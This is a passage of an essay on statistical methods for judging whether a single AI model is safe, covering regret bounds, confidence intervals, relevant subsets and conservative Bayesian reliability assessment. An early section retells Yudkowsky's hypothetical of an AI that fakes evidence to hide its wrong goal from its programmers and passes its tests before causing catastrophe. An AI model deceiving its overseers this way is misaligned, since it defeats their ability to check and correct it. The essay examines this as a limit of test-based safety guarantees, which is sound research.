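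Imagine someone who knows nothing about horses but hears the recommendations of N advisers before every race. The bettor's regret is the difference between the bettor's average loss and that of the adviser who turns out to have been best. A standard strategy is to split each stake among the advisers and give each a weight of e^(−η × losses so far), where η controls how quickly the weight of a bad adviser shrinks. If every loss is between 0 and 1, then after T races

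average regret ≤ √(ln N / 2T).

The proof tracks the sum of the advisers' weights, which is always at least as large as the best adviser's weight but shrinks whenever the bettor loses money. Together, these facts imply that the total regret is at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8, and choosing η to minimize this expression gives the bound. No step requires the races to be independent, so the bound holds even if an opponent fixes the results to hurt the bettor. With a billion advisers, 10,000 races and losses of up to a dollar per race, the bettor loses at most about 3 cents more per race than the best adviser, on average.

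This is possible because the guarantee is relative. Steinhardt assumes that at least one of the available predictors has a low error, and the method then does almost as well as that predictor. If all the advisers are bad, the bettor will do badly too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, replied in the comments with a case he had used before against guarantees based on an AI's past behaviour. In it, an AI has the goal of maximizing smiles and has so far always produced them by making people happy. It improves itself until it can see that its programmers have misjudged its goal, and it fakes evidence to keep them from finding out. Once it has the technology, it fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. Under the approval rule, such a system could pass any number of test prompts, and the upper limit would be correct for the test conditions but would not apply to what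 the system does later. Neyman's theorem does not cover this case either, because his 1937 long-run claim requires the data to follow the assumed probability law.

Steinhardt thought the example a poor test of any statistical method, because answering it involves so much hand-waving. He also doubted that a change of context would trouble an agent with roughly human intelligence. Another commenter objected that people often make mistakes when the context changes. Adapting well would also not solve the problem in the example, because the AI already understands its new situation perfectly well. It acts badly because it has the wrong goal, and being good at adapting would make it more dangerous.

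Steinhardt's more concrete proposal was to give the AI an extra action, "query programmer", with a small fixed penalty such as 0.001. The AI would ask whenever it was seriously uncertain and would gradually come to act alone. Steinhardt admitted that this needs a way to put an upper bound on the regret of the other actions. Yudkowsky similarly suggested an AI that learns what its programmers value and asks them when its model is ambiguous.

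They differed more on whether Bayesian methods have an advantage. Steinhardt argued that nobody can guarantee anything without assumptions, since moving a speck of dust might destroy the universe. Even assuming that the world follows a fairly simple program does not help much, because for every such program there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until the present decision and then attaches an immense penalty to it. A Bayesian gives the longer program a low prior probability, which in Steinhardt's view ignores the problem. He seems right that both approaches need an assumption about cases unlike those already seen. But accepting this also means accepting Yudkowsky's point about the guarantee, because good behaviour in the past cannot supply that assumption.

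### Regret when one error is catastrophic

A regret bound limits total regret, so its usefulness depends on whether the user can survive the individual losses. Suppose an AI chooses among ten policies for each of 10,000 decisions, and a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1 and anything else as 0. The bound is √(10,000 × ln 10 / 2), or about 107, so the AI could cause, on average, up to 107 more catastrophes than the best of the ten policies without violating the guarantee. That is about 1 percent of the decisions, which would be an excellent result for someone betting on horses who can survive each lost bet.

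Stronger assumptions give better bounds. If one of ten advisers always knows whether an action is safe, the AI can follow the majority of those who have not yet been wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining advisers, so the AI can make at most three mistakes. But it learns which advisers are unreliable only by making these mistakes, and the first one may be fatal.

Being able to ask the programmers changes this, if they answer correctly. Asking before all 10,000 decisions would avoid every catastrophe, with a total loss of 10. The hard part is deciding when the AI may stop asking. That decision requires an absolute limit on the harm from acting alone, which a regret bound does not provide.

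### Deciding about one model

The main objection to Neyman's view came in response to his 1934 presentation of confidence intervals. According to *The Second Controversy*, an account of disputes over survey sampling, the statistician Arthur Bowley wondered whether they were a "confidence trick" and asked whether such an interval really leads to "what we need". A regulator judging one model needs to know whether that model is safe. A commenter on Steinhardt's essay described the same gap between how a procedure performs in repeated situations and a justified claim about the case at hand. The commenter considered this only an objection in principle, because people have learned many true things with such methods.

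Neyman answered that the regulator should act on the rule. *Frequentists Are Closet Bayesians*, a critical blog post, quotes him as writing in 1938 that a decision to assert something does not imply knowledge or even belief, and is "an act of will". In 1941 he wrote that we may decide to "behave as if we actually knew" that the true value lies in the interval. A textbook chapter, *Confidence and Inductive Behavior*, presents the theory as a denial that people make inferences at all.

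The guarantee applies even if the regulator tests only one model. Before the regulator tests M, the rule has at most a 5 percent chance of approving it if it is unsafe. A regulator who finds this too risky for a powerful model can choose a stricter rule. For example, requiring 688 clean prompts instead of 299 reduces this limit to 0.1 percent for the same threshold. These probabilities are reasons to choose one rule over another, even if the regulator uses the chosen rule only once.

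However, the view provides no further guidance once the test is done. Neyman imagines two statisticians who analyse the same data with different 95 percent procedures. One reports that θ lies between 1 and 3, the other that it lies between 4 and 5. At least one of them is wrong, and the 95 percent figure cannot be used to find out which. Neyman advises whoever has to use the results to study the long-run properties of both procedures and then choose one. If a regulator learns after a clean test that M's supplier has a record of hidden defects, the rule still leads to approval unless it took such information into account from the start.

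Neyman was open to using more information where it exists. In the blood-sugar example, he wrote that knowing the distribution of the true values would make the estimates more precise, through Bayes' formula. But this distribution is usually unknown. He thought that without it, a statistician could offer error rates over a long and varied series of problems, and that whether anyone finds this satisfactory "is a subjective matter".

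## The view that coverage applies to the single case unless known facts say otherwise

Under Neyman's view, a regulator knows what to do with model M after a clean test but has no figure for how likely M's limit is to be right. Most people who use confidence intervals want such a figure and take it to be 95 percent. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) quotes the psychologists Masson and Loftus, who give an interval a 95 percent probability of containing the true average "in the absence of any other information". Morey and colleagues call this step a fallacy, but statisticians have tried since the 1950s to turn the condition about other information into an exact rule. Under such a rule, 95 percent is a default that applies to M's limit until somebody knows a fact that puts the limit in a group with different coverage.

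### Fisher's subsets and Buehler's bets

Fisher thought that a probability applies to a particular case only if nobody can recognize a smaller group of cases that includes it and has a different frequency. In 1956 he used this idea against B. L. Welch's method for comparing the averages of two populations. Casella writes in *Conditional Inference from Confidence Sets* that, among cases where the two samples happened to show equal spread, Welch's method rejected a true hypothesis more often than its stated error rate. Casella adds that Fisher chose such groups by intuition and never gave a general method for finding them.

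Robert Buehler turned the idea into a betting game in 1959. Cousins (2011), in *Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits*, retells it with two players. After each experiment, Peter announces a 95 percent limit and offers odds of 19 to 1 that it is right. Paula sees the same data and knows no more than Peter about the true value. She may bet against him, bet on his side or pass, following a strategy that she fixes in advance. When she bets against him, she risks 5 cents to win 95. If Peter's limits are right with probability c in the cases she picks, her average profit per bet, in dollars, is

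(1 − c) × 0.95 − c × 0.05 = 0.95 − c.

Paula doesn't know the true value, so she needs a group of results in which c is below 0.95 for every possible true value. Buehler called such a group a semi-relevant subset. It is a relevant subset if c is below 0.95 by at least some fixed amount, such as one percentage point, whatever the true value is. A subset can also be biased the other way, with coverage above 95 percent, in which case Paula bets on Peter's side. Under the default view, the 95 percent can serve as odds on a single limit if no opponent can use features of the data to make a profit whatever the true value is.

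### A coin that chooses the test

Cox (1958), in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*, imagined a random device that chooses between a precise and an imprecise measuring instrument. The experimenter knows which one it chose. Müller and Norets (2016), in *Credibility of Confidence Sets in Nonstandard Econometric Problems*, give a numerical version in which the measurement error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 or 5, depending on a fair coin flip. An interval that extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side has 95 percent coverage with either instrument. But a statistician could instead use 2.58 standard deviations with the precise instrument and 1.70 with the imprecise one. Coverage is then 99 percent with the precise instrument and 91 percent with the imprecise one, which still averages 95 percent.

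The second procedure produces intervals that average 11.1 units long instead of 11.8, so a statistician who looks only at overall coverage and average length will prefer it. But once the coin has landed, the right figure is 99 percent for the precise instrument or 91 percent for the imprecise one. Paula can bet against Peter whenever he uses the imprecise instrument and make an average of 4 cents per bet.

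Cox's original example was a hypothesis test. The most powerful test with an overall error rate of 5 percent has an error rate of nearly 10 percent with the imprecise instrument and almost zero with the precise one. Cox accepted this test for someone who only wants a rule with certain long-run properties, though he doubted that those properties were sensible to ask for. For someone who wants to learn from the data actually collected, he called the test "surely no good", because a measurement means the same thing whether or not a different instrument might have been used.

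The result of the coin toss shows how well the experiment measures the unknown quantity but gives no information about the quantity itself. Fisher called this kind of feature an ancillary statistic, and Cox recommended calculating error rates only among results that share it. An evaluator who draws lots to decide whether each model gets a long or short test should therefore calculate error rates separately for each test length.

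### Two draws from a uniform distribution

The second example involves no coin toss, but one can still tell from the data how informative they are. Morey and colleagues present it as the rescue of a 10-metre submarine that has lost contact with its support ship. The hatch is exactly halfway along the submarine, and two bubbles rise from random points along its length. The crew on the surface has one attempt to drop a line to the hatch.

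If distance is measured in submarine lengths, the two bubbles are independent draws from a uniform distribution of width 1, centred on the unknown position θ. The interval between the bubbles contains θ if they fall on opposite sides of θ, which happens half the time. So the interval has 50 percent coverage for every θ.

Suppose the draws are a distance r apart. The lower one can then lie anywhere from θ − 1/2 to θ + 1/2 − r, a stretch of length 1 − r, and every position on it is equally likely. The interval contains θ if the lower draw lies between θ − r and θ. For r below 1/2, this range has length r and fits entirely inside the stretch. For larger r, it includes the whole stretch. Therefore

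coverage given r = r/(1 − r) if r < 1/2, and 1 otherwise.

The interval is right one time in nine when the draws are a tenth of a length apart, one time in three when they are a quarter of a length apart, and always when they are at least half a length apart. Draws at least half a length apart occur in only a quarter of cases but account for half of all correct intervals.

Here a short interval is the most likely to be wrong, even though it looks precise. Cousins compares two pairs of draws. Draws at 0.99 and 1.01 leave θ anywhere between 0.51 and 1.49, while draws at 0.51 and 1.49 place it between 0.99 and 1.01.

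Morey and colleagues conclude that the 50 percent does not describe a particular interval. People who hold the default view can agree once they have seen how far apart the draws are, and use r/(1 − r) instead. This formula needs no prior, because θ doesn't appear in it.

The right figure also depends on how much of the data a person knows. If the distance r between the draws is more than half a length, some positions between them are impossible, because θ must be within half a length of both. Removing those positions shortens the interval to 1 − r without changing when it is correct. An interval of length 0.1 can then come from draws 0.1 apart, in which case it is right one time in nine, or from draws 0.9 apart, in which case it is certain to be right. For someone who knows only the interval's length, the right figure is 20 percent.

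### A limit on a quantity that cannot be negative

Physicists looking for a new effect often measure a quantity μ that cannot be negative, but random error can push the measured value x below zero. The same can happen in AI testing when a developer takes the share of answers a grader flagged and subtracts the grader's known rate of false alarms. If the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the usual 95 percent upper limit on μ is x + 1.64. This limit is too low only when x falls more than 1.64 below μ, which happens 5 percent of the time for every μ.

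If x is −2, the limit is −0.36, which is certainly wrong. Cousins shows that the problem extends to less extreme results. If μ is 0, half of all results are negative and 5 percent are below −1.64, so one negative result in ten produces a wrong limit. Coverage among negative results is then 90 percent, the highest it can be. It is about 68 percent if μ is 1, and zero if μ is 1.64 or more. If Paula bets against Peter whenever x is negative, she wins at least 10 percent of her bets and needs only 5 percent to break even. She can also use a higher cut-off, such as 0.7, because coverage among results below it is at most 93.4 percent.

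In the first two examples, the known fact replaced the overall figure with another exact one. Here, someone who sees a negative result knows that 95 percent is too high, but can only say that the right figure is at most 90 percent, because the exact figure depends on μ.

Some physicists avoided impossible limits by treating every negative x as zero. The limit is then never below 1.64, so it is always right if μ is below 1.64. Paula then has no bet that wins for every μ, and no subset meets the formal definition of a relevant subset. This did not reassure Cousins, because 100 percent coverage at a single value of μ is enough to keep the definition from being met. He prefers a method he developed with Gary Feldman. It uses two-sided intervals, never produces an empty one and keeps 95 percent coverage for every μ.

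The developer's limit from 299 prompts passes the betting test in the same way, but only because M might be a very safe model. The limit can never be wrong for a model with a harm rate of 0.1 percent, so if that is M's rate, even betting against the limit after every clean test loses money.

### The ordinary t interval

The same issue arises with the t interval, the standard confidence interval for an average when the spread of the measurements is unknown. Fisher had said that no recognizable subset existed in this case, but Buehler and Feddersen proved him wrong in 1963. With two measurements, the 50 percent t interval runs from one to the other. *The Conditional Level of Student's t Test* (Brown, 1967) reports that Buehler and Feddersen found a group of samples in which this interval misses at most 48.2 percent of the time, whatever the true average and spread.

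Brown extended the result to every confidence level and sample size, and showed that the gap is larger. For two measurements, the relevant subset consists of samples whose average is close to zero compared with the distance between the measurements. In this subset, a procedure with an overall error rate of α misses at most α/(2 − α) of the time, so the 50 percent interval is right at least two thirds of the time and the 95 percent interval at least 97.4 percent of the time.

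In this subset the t interval is more reliable than stated, which matters less in a safety argument than being less reliable than stated. Robinson proved in *Properties of Students t* that the t interval has no relevant subset with coverage below the stated level. According to Casella, this result led Robinson to conclude that a good procedure should have no such subsets, but that also ruling out semi-relevant ones would be too strict.

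*Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of why semi-relevant subsets are a poor guide to a single case. It divides t intervals into wide and narrow ones at some value of the sample's standard deviation. Wherever the cut-off is, wide intervals contain the true value more than 95 percent of the time and narrow ones less. The paper's sample has a standard deviation of 0.21, so its interval is wide if the cut-off is 0.1 and narrow if it is 0.3. We would then have to assign the same interval a confidence both above and below 95 percent. Buehler's stricter definition avoids this contradiction. Neither group is a relevant subset under that definition, because its coverage can be arbitrarily close to 95 percent for some values of the true spread.

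However, relevant subsets can cause a similar problem. Brown compares the sample average with zero, but the proof works for any number chosen in advance, because shifting all the measurements by a constant doesn't affect it. Every sample average is close to some number, so every sample belongs to some group in which the 50 percent interval is right at least two thirds of the time, even though half of all the intervals are wrong. The betting game avoids this paradox because Paula must choose her group before she sees the data. But someone who already has the data and wants a figure for one interval needs another rule for deciding which groups count. Ancillary statistics provide one in the first two examples, though Casella reports that the statistician Debabrata Basu found cases in which conditioning on them led to an unacceptable reference group. Cousins writes that there seems to be no general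 method for getting good coverage in all recognizable subsets.

### Bet-proof intervals

Müller and Norets call a confidence procedure bet-proof if no inspector can make an average profit at every true value by objecting to some of its intervals. The inspector gains 1 for a correct objection and loses 1/19 for a mistaken one. They measure how unreasonable a procedure is by the inspector's largest possible average winnings. With 95 percent intervals, these winnings can't exceed 0.05. The die procedure described earlier reaches that limit because an inspector who objects only to the empty intervals is always right.

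This problem occurs in practice. Economists use a method by Anderson and Rubin to estimate the effect of one variable on another when they have only weak indirect evidence. In an example from Müller and Norets, the method's 95 percent interval is empty about 1.2 percent of the time and suspiciously short another 2.7 percent. A reader would recognize that an empty interval is a sign of trouble, but could easily mistake a very short one for a precise estimate. Müller and Norets also prove that a procedure is not bet-proof if it has exactly 95 percent coverage and sometimes returns the whole range of possible values. The whole range always contains the true value, so the other intervals must contain it less than 95 percent of the time.

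They repair such procedures using a known link to Bayesian statistics. A procedure is bet-proof if, for some prior, each of its intervals has a posterior probability of at least 95 percent. They choose a prior and require every interval to include the range that has 95 percent posterior probability under that prior. They then look for the procedure that meets this requirement, keeps 95 percent coverage, and has the shortest intervals on average.

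This is a weak guarantee for one model because the condition only has to hold for some prior. The developer's limit from 299 prompts meets it with a prior that puts all its probability on a harm rate of 0.1 percent for M. A regulator who isn't certain of that rate learns little from knowing that the limit is bet-proof.

### A price in a betting market

Paula profits only on average over many bets. In *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021) want a figure for one observed interval, so they add a market in which many well-informed traders buy and sell bets on whether that interval contains the true value. Anyone who misprices a bet can then face a guaranteed loss, known as a Dutch Book, on a single interval.

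In their example, each of two draws is equally likely to be θ − 1, θ or θ + 1, where θ is an unknown whole number. The interval from the smaller draw to the larger contains θ with probability 7/9. If the draws are 3 and 5, θ must be 4, so a bet that pays a dollar if the interval contains θ has a market price of a dollar. Someone who still sold that bet for 78 cents would lose 22 cents to any buyer who resold it. If both draws are 3, the interval contains θ only a third of the time, and the market price is 33 cents. Without a market, prices of 7/9 for the interval and 2/9 against it would be consistent even when both draws are 3, and no opponent could force a loss on that one bet.

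Pawitan and colleagues prove that confidence has no relevant subsets if it is based on the full likelihood, meaning the probability of the complete data under each possible value of θ. Ordinary confidence meets this condition when a single summary of the data contains all the information about θ. Otherwise the statistician must condition on an ancillary statistic, such as the distance between the two draws. They conclude that the resulting confidence level applies to the observed interval itself.

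The theorem applies only to continuous data with one unknown quantity. Brown showed that the same protection does not extend to the t interval, where the spread is also unknown. With counts, such as the number of harmful answers in a test, confidence and coverage agree only approximately in large samples, and such approximations are usually poor when the count is zero.

The traders in the market also take for granted much of what the argument is meant to establish. They agree to price an interval at a third because they treat the frequency among similar intervals as the probability for this one. A trader who followed Neyman would refuse to name a price. It would also be impossible to settle a bet on M's limit, because nobody will ever know M's exact harm rate.

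Martin (2023), in *Fisher's underworld and the behavioral—statistical reliability balance in scientific inference*, uses betting more modestly. Fisher had described a chain of gamblers in which the first bets on a die, the second bets that the first will lose money in the long run, and the third bets against the second. Martin compares the second gambler to a statistician and the third to a critic who looks for systematic errors to exploit. Because the truth rarely comes out, the critic has to judge the reliability of the method rather than the correctness of a particular conclusion. This seems the better reading of the betting test for a safety case. If a reviewer can name a feature of the test results that makes the developer's 95 percent too high for every harm rate, the developer should withdraw the figure. But failing to find such a feature does not establish that the probability for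 M is 95 percent.

### Confidence as a forecast

Lee (2026), in *Confidence as Forecast*, defends the default without a market. He treats "this interval is right" as an event to forecast, as a meteorologist forecasts rain, and asks which number would score best. One common score is the Brier loss, the squared difference between the forecast q and the outcome, which is 1 if the interval is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the procedure has coverage c, the average loss is

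c(1 − q)² + (1 − c)q² = c(1 − c) + (c − q)².

The average loss is smallest when the forecast q equals the coverage c. With 95 percent coverage, a forecast of 0.95 has an average loss of 0.0475, and a forecast of 1 has an average loss of 0.05. Neyman's instruction is to state that the interval contains the true value. Lee treats this as a forecast of 1, which does slightly worse than 0.95, but he concedes that Neyman may not have meant it as a forecast.

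Lee also has a theorem about when to change the forecast. Suppose coverage among results with a feature T is g(T), and the function g is the same for every true value. Then forecasting g(T) gives a lower average loss than any other forecast based on T, whatever the true value. In the submarine example, the distance between the bubbles is such a feature. A constant forecast of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.25, and in Lee's simulations a forecast based on the distance reduced it to about 0.12. He admits that most real problems have no feature that meets this condition, and recommends keeping the original 95 percent when none exists.

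That fallback is not always the best choice. Lee writes that without such a feature, any forecast that varies with the data will do better for some true values and worse for others. Cousins's example contradicts this. Coverage among negative results depends on μ but is never above 90 percent, so switching the forecast from 0.95 to 0.90 whenever x is negative lowers the average loss for every μ. Brown's subset is another counterexample. Raising the forecast for a 50 percent t interval to two thirds in that subset lowers the average loss for every true mean and spread.

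Scoring confidence statements is older than Lee's paper. Casella describes work from the 1980s in which statisticians report a confidence that can vary with the data and judge it by the same squared difference. In 1989, Lawrence Brown and Jiunn Hwang studied intervals of fixed width around one measurement with a known error distribution. They showed that, among reports whose stated confidence is not too high on average, none does better overall than the constant figure. This gives the default firm support in some simple problems.

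Lee's calculation assumes that coverage is the same for every true value. This assumption fails for harm rates, because the coverage of the limit from 299 prompts varies with the harm rate. The best constant forecast therefore differs between models, and 0.95 is only a lower bound on it.

A more basic difficulty is that the score is an average over repeated tests, while M's one limit produces a single loss. If the limit is right, a forecast of 1 loses nothing and a forecast of 0.95 loses 0.0025. If it is wrong, they lose 1 and 0.9025. The forecast of 0.95 has the lower average loss only because the two outcomes are weighted at 95 and 5 percent, and the dispute is about whether those weights apply to M. Under a scoring rule of this kind, the best forecast is always the probability used to calculate the average, so it would be 0.60 in the earlier example of a supplier with 60 percent coverage.

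Lee replies that people who don't know whether an interval is right still have to name a number. He considers the number objective because it is a frequency in a clearly specified group of intervals, even though the choice of group depends on what the forecaster knows. This is good advice once everyone agrees on the group, but it doesn't solve the reference class problem, which is how to choose the group. Morey and colleagues had already raised this objection against Miller and Ulrich, two psychologists who defended a similar reading of confidence intervals. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* also classes assigning a 95 percent probability to one observed interval as a fallacy.

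Lee does answer another objection from Morey and colleagues, who point out that one 50 percent interval can lie entirely inside another. If both had a 50 percent chance of containing the hatch, there would be no chance of the hatch being in the part of the wider interval outside the narrower one. Lee replies that someone who looks at both intervals is using a combined procedure with its own coverage. For example, another 50 percent procedure for the submarine always gives an interval 0.29 submarine lengths wide, centred between the bubbles. When the bubbles are a quarter of a length apart, this interval contains the hatch 39 percent of the time and the interval between the bubbles contains it 33 percent of the time, so the hatch is in the wider interval but outside the narrower one 6 percent of the time.

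In his companion paper, Lee argues that frequentists already give probabilities to events that have happened but that nobody has observed. A patient with a positive flu test either has flu or does not, yet her doctor can reasonably say that the probability is 81 percent. Lee calculates this from a test that is positive for 75 percent of patients with flu and negative for 98 percent of those without it, in a region where 10 percent of patients have flu. If only 1 percent had flu, the probability after a positive test would be 27 percent. Coverage resembles the 75 and 98 percent figures, which describe how the test performs on patients with and without flu. A confidence procedure has no counterpart to the 10 percent figure, the share of patients who have flu.

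## The view that a claim about one model needs a prior

The doctor in the flu example could give a probability for her patient because she knew how common flu was in the region. Reliability engineers at City, University of London argue that anyone who judges a single safety-critical system needs a starting probability of this kind. They work mostly on nuclear shutdown software, aircraft controls and self-driving cars, but a regulator must also judge how probable it is that the claim about model M is true.

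Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. The first is uncertainty about the world, since nobody knows which inputs will make a program fail or when those inputs will arrive. The failure probability per use (the counterpart of the harm rate p) measures this. The second is uncertainty about the assessment, since a claim that the failure probability is below one in 1,000 may be false because the evidence is thin or an assumption behind it is wrong. They want assessors to state this second uncertainty as a probability too, meaning a degree of belief.

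Their standard example is the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The software that shuts down the reactor was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review then found that one in 1,000 would be enough for the plant as a whole, and the regulators accepted the weaker figure. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, ask whether the regulators treated one in 1,000 as true and, if they were only 99 percent confident in it, how they accounted for the other 1 percent, but there were no clear answers.

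Calculating the posterior probability that a particular model is bad requires a prior as well as test results. The prior may depend on how common bad models are among those tested.

### The worst case before any test

Suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − x that p is at most y, and can't say anything more. The probability that the next use causes harm is then the average of p over the assessor's beliefs. To find its highest possible value, Bishop and colleagues move each part of the belief to the top of its range. The part below y goes to y itself, and the doubtful part goes to 1, a system that always fails. The average is

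(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

With a doubt of 5 percent and a claimed harm rate of 1 percent, this comes to 5.95 percent, of which the doubt contributes 5 points. With the same doubt, a claimed harm rate of 0.1 percent would lower the result only to 5.1 percent.

This is very demanding at the levels safety engineers need. An assessor who wants to use one in 1,000 as the failure probability in a wider safety case might argue for a stronger claim, one in 10,000, to leave a margin. Under the formula, this works only with 99.91 percent confidence in the stronger claim. If the safety case needs one in 100,000, the required confidence is above 99.999 percent, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that any expert would express such confidence or be believed.

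Beliefs less extreme than the fear that a system always fails can have a similar effect. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an assessor who considers 0.3 percent the most likely failure probability, with a long tail of belief toward higher values. If this assessor is 67 percent confident that the true figure is below 1 percent, the average of the assessor's beliefs is 1 percent. They also asked 12 safety experts about a nuclear safety system. The group was about 90 percent confident that the system's failure probability was below 1 percent, yet the average of their beliefs was 1 percent.

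### Putting a confidence level in place of the doubt

The doubt x is the chance that this model is bad, whereas the 5 percent in a 95 percent confidence limit is the largest chance that a bad model has of passing the test. The developer's 95 percent limit of 1 percent therefore does not justify setting x to 0.05. Bishop and colleagues take this step in an introductory example. They write that after 4,602 demands without a failure, one can claim with 99 percent confidence that the failure probability is below one in 1,000, and they explain this as a 0.01 probability that it is higher. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a later paper partly from the same group, that the two kinds of confidence have "radically different meanings".

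The step is correct for a particular prior. If all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely before the test, then the probability that p exceeds y after n clean prompts is

(1 − y)^(n + 1).

For 299 prompts and a rate of 1 percent, this is 4.9 percent, almost the same as the 5 percent in the confidence limit. However, someone with this prior believes before the test that M has a 99 percent chance of a harm rate above 1 percent, and an even chance of causing harm on more than half of all prompts. Few people would believe this about a model that a developer wants to release. Other priors give different answers. For example, an assessor who considered harm rates of 0.5 and 1.1 percent equally likely before the test would still see a 14 percent chance, after a clean result, that the developer's claim is false.

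Even with the uniform prior, x + y − xy is the wrong formula after the test, because a single clean answer rules out a model that always causes harm. Under that prior, the probability that the next prompt causes harm is 1/301, or about 0.33 percent, not the 5.95 percent that the formula gives. The formula suits a doubt held before testing, which the test results should then update through Bayes' theorem.

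### Conservative Bayesian inference

The City group does this with conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior, with a probability for every range of harm rates. Zhao and colleagues object that a complete prior usually contains assumptions that nobody has justified, often chosen to make the mathematics easy. These assumptions matter most when there are no failures, as in the developer's test.

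Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, set out the procedure. The assessor

1. chooses the quantity of interest, such as the probability of harm on the next use;
2. specifies how likely the test results are for each possible harm rate;
3. writes down only those parts of a prior that the evidence supports;
4. considers every complete prior that agrees with them;
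5. finds the one that gives the worst answer after the test.

For the developer's test, suppose the assessor was 95 percent confident beforehand that p is at most 1 percent. Bishop and colleagues prove that the worst prior again has only two points. It puts probability 1 − x on y and probability x on some higher rate z. After n clean prompts, the probability of harm on the next one is

[(1 − x)(1 − y)^n × y + x(1 − z)^n × z] / [(1 − x)(1 − y)^n + x(1 − z)^n].

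The clean test almost rules out a very high z, and a z barely above y adds little harm, so the worst value lies in between. For 299 prompts, it is about 1.34 percent, which gives a result of 1.006 percent, down from the 5.95 percent the same assessor had to accept before the test. Most of that improvement comes from the first 50 clean prompts, which bring the figure down to 1.04 percent.

The worst prior depends on both the data and the claim being assessed. The original prior placed the doubt on a model that always fails. An assessor who kept that prior would drop all doubt after one answer without a failure and conclude that the risk is exactly 1 percent, which is slightly too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst prior for a system that must get through any number of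 future uses without failing, and stress that a prior that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another.

No amount of failure-free testing can bring the result below y, because the worst prior puts all the favourable belief at y. To go lower, an assessor has to defend a further belief, and Bishop and colleagues suggest a probability that the system has no faults. In one of their examples, the assessor is 99 percent confident that the failure probability is at most 0.05 percent, and the worst case after 1,000 demands without a failure is 0.050 percent. If the assessor can also give a 50 percent probability to the system being free of faults, the worst case drops to 0.019 percent. Such a belief is reasonable for a simple shutdown program that engineers have checked line by line, but it is hard to see what would support it for a large language model.

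### Miles without a fatal accident

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. The RAND Corporation had used the classical formula to calculate that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 percent confidence that it is at least as safe as those drivers.

Suppose the manufacturer aimed for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and an assessor has some confidence, before any road tests, that it succeeded. The worst prior puts this confidence on a car that only just meets the goal, and the remaining doubt on one just worse than a human driver. If h is the human fatality rate per mile and g is the goal, n miles without a fatality multiply the odds in favour of the car by about

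e^(n(h − g)).

A final confidence of 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts at 90 percent has odds of 9 to 1 and needs the road tests to multiply them by 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts at 10 percent needs a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. RAND's 275 million miles would be right for an assessor who starts at almost exactly even odds. A regulator who takes the classical result as a 95 percent probability is therefore in effect assuming those starting odds, perhaps without knowing it.

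The conservative method can require more miles than the classical one even when the assessor is optimistic. In another of the paper's examples, the cars have caused 43 deaths and the target is a death rate 20 percent lower than that of human drivers. The classical method then requires 5 billion miles, while the conservative one requires 79 billion even with 90 percent prior confidence. A car as safe as the manufacturer intended would cause about one death every 9 billion miles, so 43 deaths are strong evidence that the cars missed that goal.

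### Evidence from earlier similar systems

An assessor could base the 90 percent on how often similar systems, built and checked in a similar way, turned out to be safe. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues turn this into a two-level model in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (2018). At the first level, a development process produces systems with different failure probabilities, and an unknown share θ of them are perfect. At the second, each system has its own record of successes and failures. The records of earlier systems are evidence about θ, which is the prior probability that the next system from the same process is perfect.

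This is a formal way to use evidence about a population to support a claim about one of its members. Suppose 90 percent of the systems a process produces are perfect and the rest fail on average once in 1,000 demands. A new system from that process has a 90 percent probability of being perfect, which rises to 96 percent after it handles 1,000 demands without failure. The new system must come from the same process, as in the earlier example of 59 safe models. But the developer in that example had to know that the 59 models were safe, while this method requires only records without failures.

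Nobody knows θ, so the assessor needs a prior for it as well. The paper shows that this prior can be too vague to be useful. If the assessor specifies only a 5 percent probability that θ is below 90 percent, no number of successful earlier systems will reduce that probability. The worst prior that fits this statement puts all its probability right around 90 percent, where the evidence can't distinguish values just below from values just above.

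The assessor can learn from earlier systems after adding a second statement, such as a 10 percent chance that θ is below 99 percent. If imperfect systems are assumed to fail once in 1,000 demands, ten earlier systems with 10,000 clean demands each reduce the first doubt from 5 to 2.1 percent. Testing each of the ten 100 times longer makes almost no difference, because 10,000 clean demands already show that a system is very probably perfect. With 50 systems instead of ten, the doubt falls to 0.05 percent. An AI developer usually has few earlier models from a similar process, so its situation would be closer to the case with ten systems.

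Developers also want to carry over evidence from an old version to a new one. In the study of self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues consider a car whose old version has driven the required 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99 percent confident, it needs 19 million miles of its own. At 80 percent confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the assessor has replaced a 90 percent belief about the old version's safety with a weaker belief about how the two versions compare.

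Beyond a certain point, further success by the old version increases the testing that the new one needs. This happens because the worst prior includes a small probability that the old version is almost perfect and the new one slightly too dangerous, and each mile the old version drives without incident makes this more believable. Salako and colleagues find that similar-sounding claims of "no worse than" can support quite different conclusions, so a developer who relies on such a comparison should state exactly what it means.

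### A claim of one in a billion

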